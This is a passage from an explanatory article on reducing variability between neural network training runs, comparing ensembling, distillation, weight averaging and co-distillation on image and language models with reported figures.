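Summers and Dinneen report that accelerated ensembling reduced variability by 48%, flips and crops by 37%, and the two together by 61%. Each figure is the average reduction across five measures, including disagreement. The spread in accuracy alone fell by 27%, 27% and 38%, respectively.

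The remedies worked less well elsewhere. On ImageNet, flips and crops cut disagreement from 20.7% to 18.2% but did not reduce the spread in accuracy. With only 20 runs per method, though, a small change could easily have gone undetected. Accelerated ensembling did not help on MNIST. With a small language model, it reduced disagreement but made the predictions worse on average.

### Ensembles of language models

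Kim and colleagues tested whether ensembles could make better use of limited text. They trained language models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the seed, and averaged their predictions. A single model had a loss of 3.57 on held-out text, and an ensemble of eight had 3.32. This 0.25 improvement is about 30 times the spread between seeds.

Ensembles also did better than larger models. Extrapolating from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues estimate that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members were added, if each used the settings that work best for a single model. Three such models were enough to get below 3.43. The estimated limit is 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembles, which train each member for longer with a weaker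 safeguard against overfitting. The ensemble of eight used these settings. All these limits come from curves fitted to a few points, and Kim and colleagues advise treating them as rough estimates.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also improved, averaging 58.5% for one model and 63.0% for five across three benchmarks. These are gains in average performance, which is a different benefit from a smaller spread.

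Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate existing ones. They had the eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, which preserves 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distillation saves compute only when people use the model, since training it took about 33 billion tokens in addition to the training of the original eight.

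### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several networks, instead of their predictions, can give one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if the networks lie in the same loss basin, so that the loss stays low on the line between them.

The two-weight network from earlier, with output w₁w₂x, shows why. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the task perfectly, so averaging the two networks' predictions gives the right answer. But averaging their weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

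Kim and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. When they averaged the weights of two separately pretrained models, accuracy on the three multiple-choice benchmarks fell to 35.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They then trained eight copies of one pretrained model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, further on mathematical text. Mean accuracy on three mathematics tests was 35.8% for a single copy, 40.6% when they averaged the eight copies' predictions, and 41.3% when they averaged the copies' weights.

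Averaging the networks' weights is more likely to work if they share a starting point, but it can still fail. The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier all started from the same pretrained weights and still ended up in two basins. A developer can check whether averaging worked by testing the averaged network, which takes no further training.

### Training networks to agree

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement during training, so that a single network would be enough at the end. They start with a network's lead, the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities for an image. Two networks can classify an image differently only if the total difference between their probabilities is at least as large as the smaller lead. Disagreement should therefore fall if the leads grow or the probabilities move closer together.

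To increase the leads, they added a term to the loss that penalises spreading probability over many categories. To bring the probabilities closer together, they used co-distillation, which trains two networks at the same time on a combined loss:

combined loss = loss of network 1 + loss of network 2 + β × distance between their predictions

The number β sets how strongly the networks must agree. After training, the developer keeps one network and discards the other. The table compares networks from separate training runs, not the two trained together in one run.

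| Data | Disagreement, ordinary training (%) | With larger leads only (%) | With both methods (%) | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, both methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.72 | 5.59 | 4.21 | 93.97 | 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77 | 26.55 | 17.09 | 73.26 | 76.53 |
| ImageNet | 15.22 | 14.92 | 11.05 | 76.00 | 76.56 |

Co-distillation produced nearly all of the improvement. It doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when the network is used. Training two networks and distilling them into a third took three times the usual computation and reduced disagreement less, to 4.47% on CIFAR-10 and 12.92% on ImageNet.

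Bhojanapalli and colleagues report each method at the settings that gave it the lowest disagreement, which makes all the methods look slightly better than they are. This effect is too small to explain the gains from co-distillation.

The spread in accuracy did not clearly shrink. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.11 points with ordinary training and 0.15 with both methods, but ten runs of each are too few to tell these values apart. The fall in disagreement from 5.72% to 4.21% would lower the noise limit only from 0.17 to 0.15 points. A method can therefore make individual answers more stable while barely changing how much overall accuracy varies.

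### An ensemble is a different product

A developer who tests one network and then deploys an ensemble has not measured the accuracy of what they deploy. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, single networks scored about 90.0%. Averaging two added 1.8 points, and averaging four added another 0.9. If a researcher tests a new method as an ensemble of four and an old one as a single network, the new method leads by 2.7 points, about ten times the spread between single networks, even if the two methods are equally good.

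A distilled network or one with averaged weights also needs its own test before anyone relies on it. Combining networks may be a poor substitute for extra training where speed matters. Five networks take five times as much computation per image as one, and the most thorough combination in Summers and Dinneen's table takes 810 times as much. Over a product's lifetime, this could use far more computation than the extra training it avoids.
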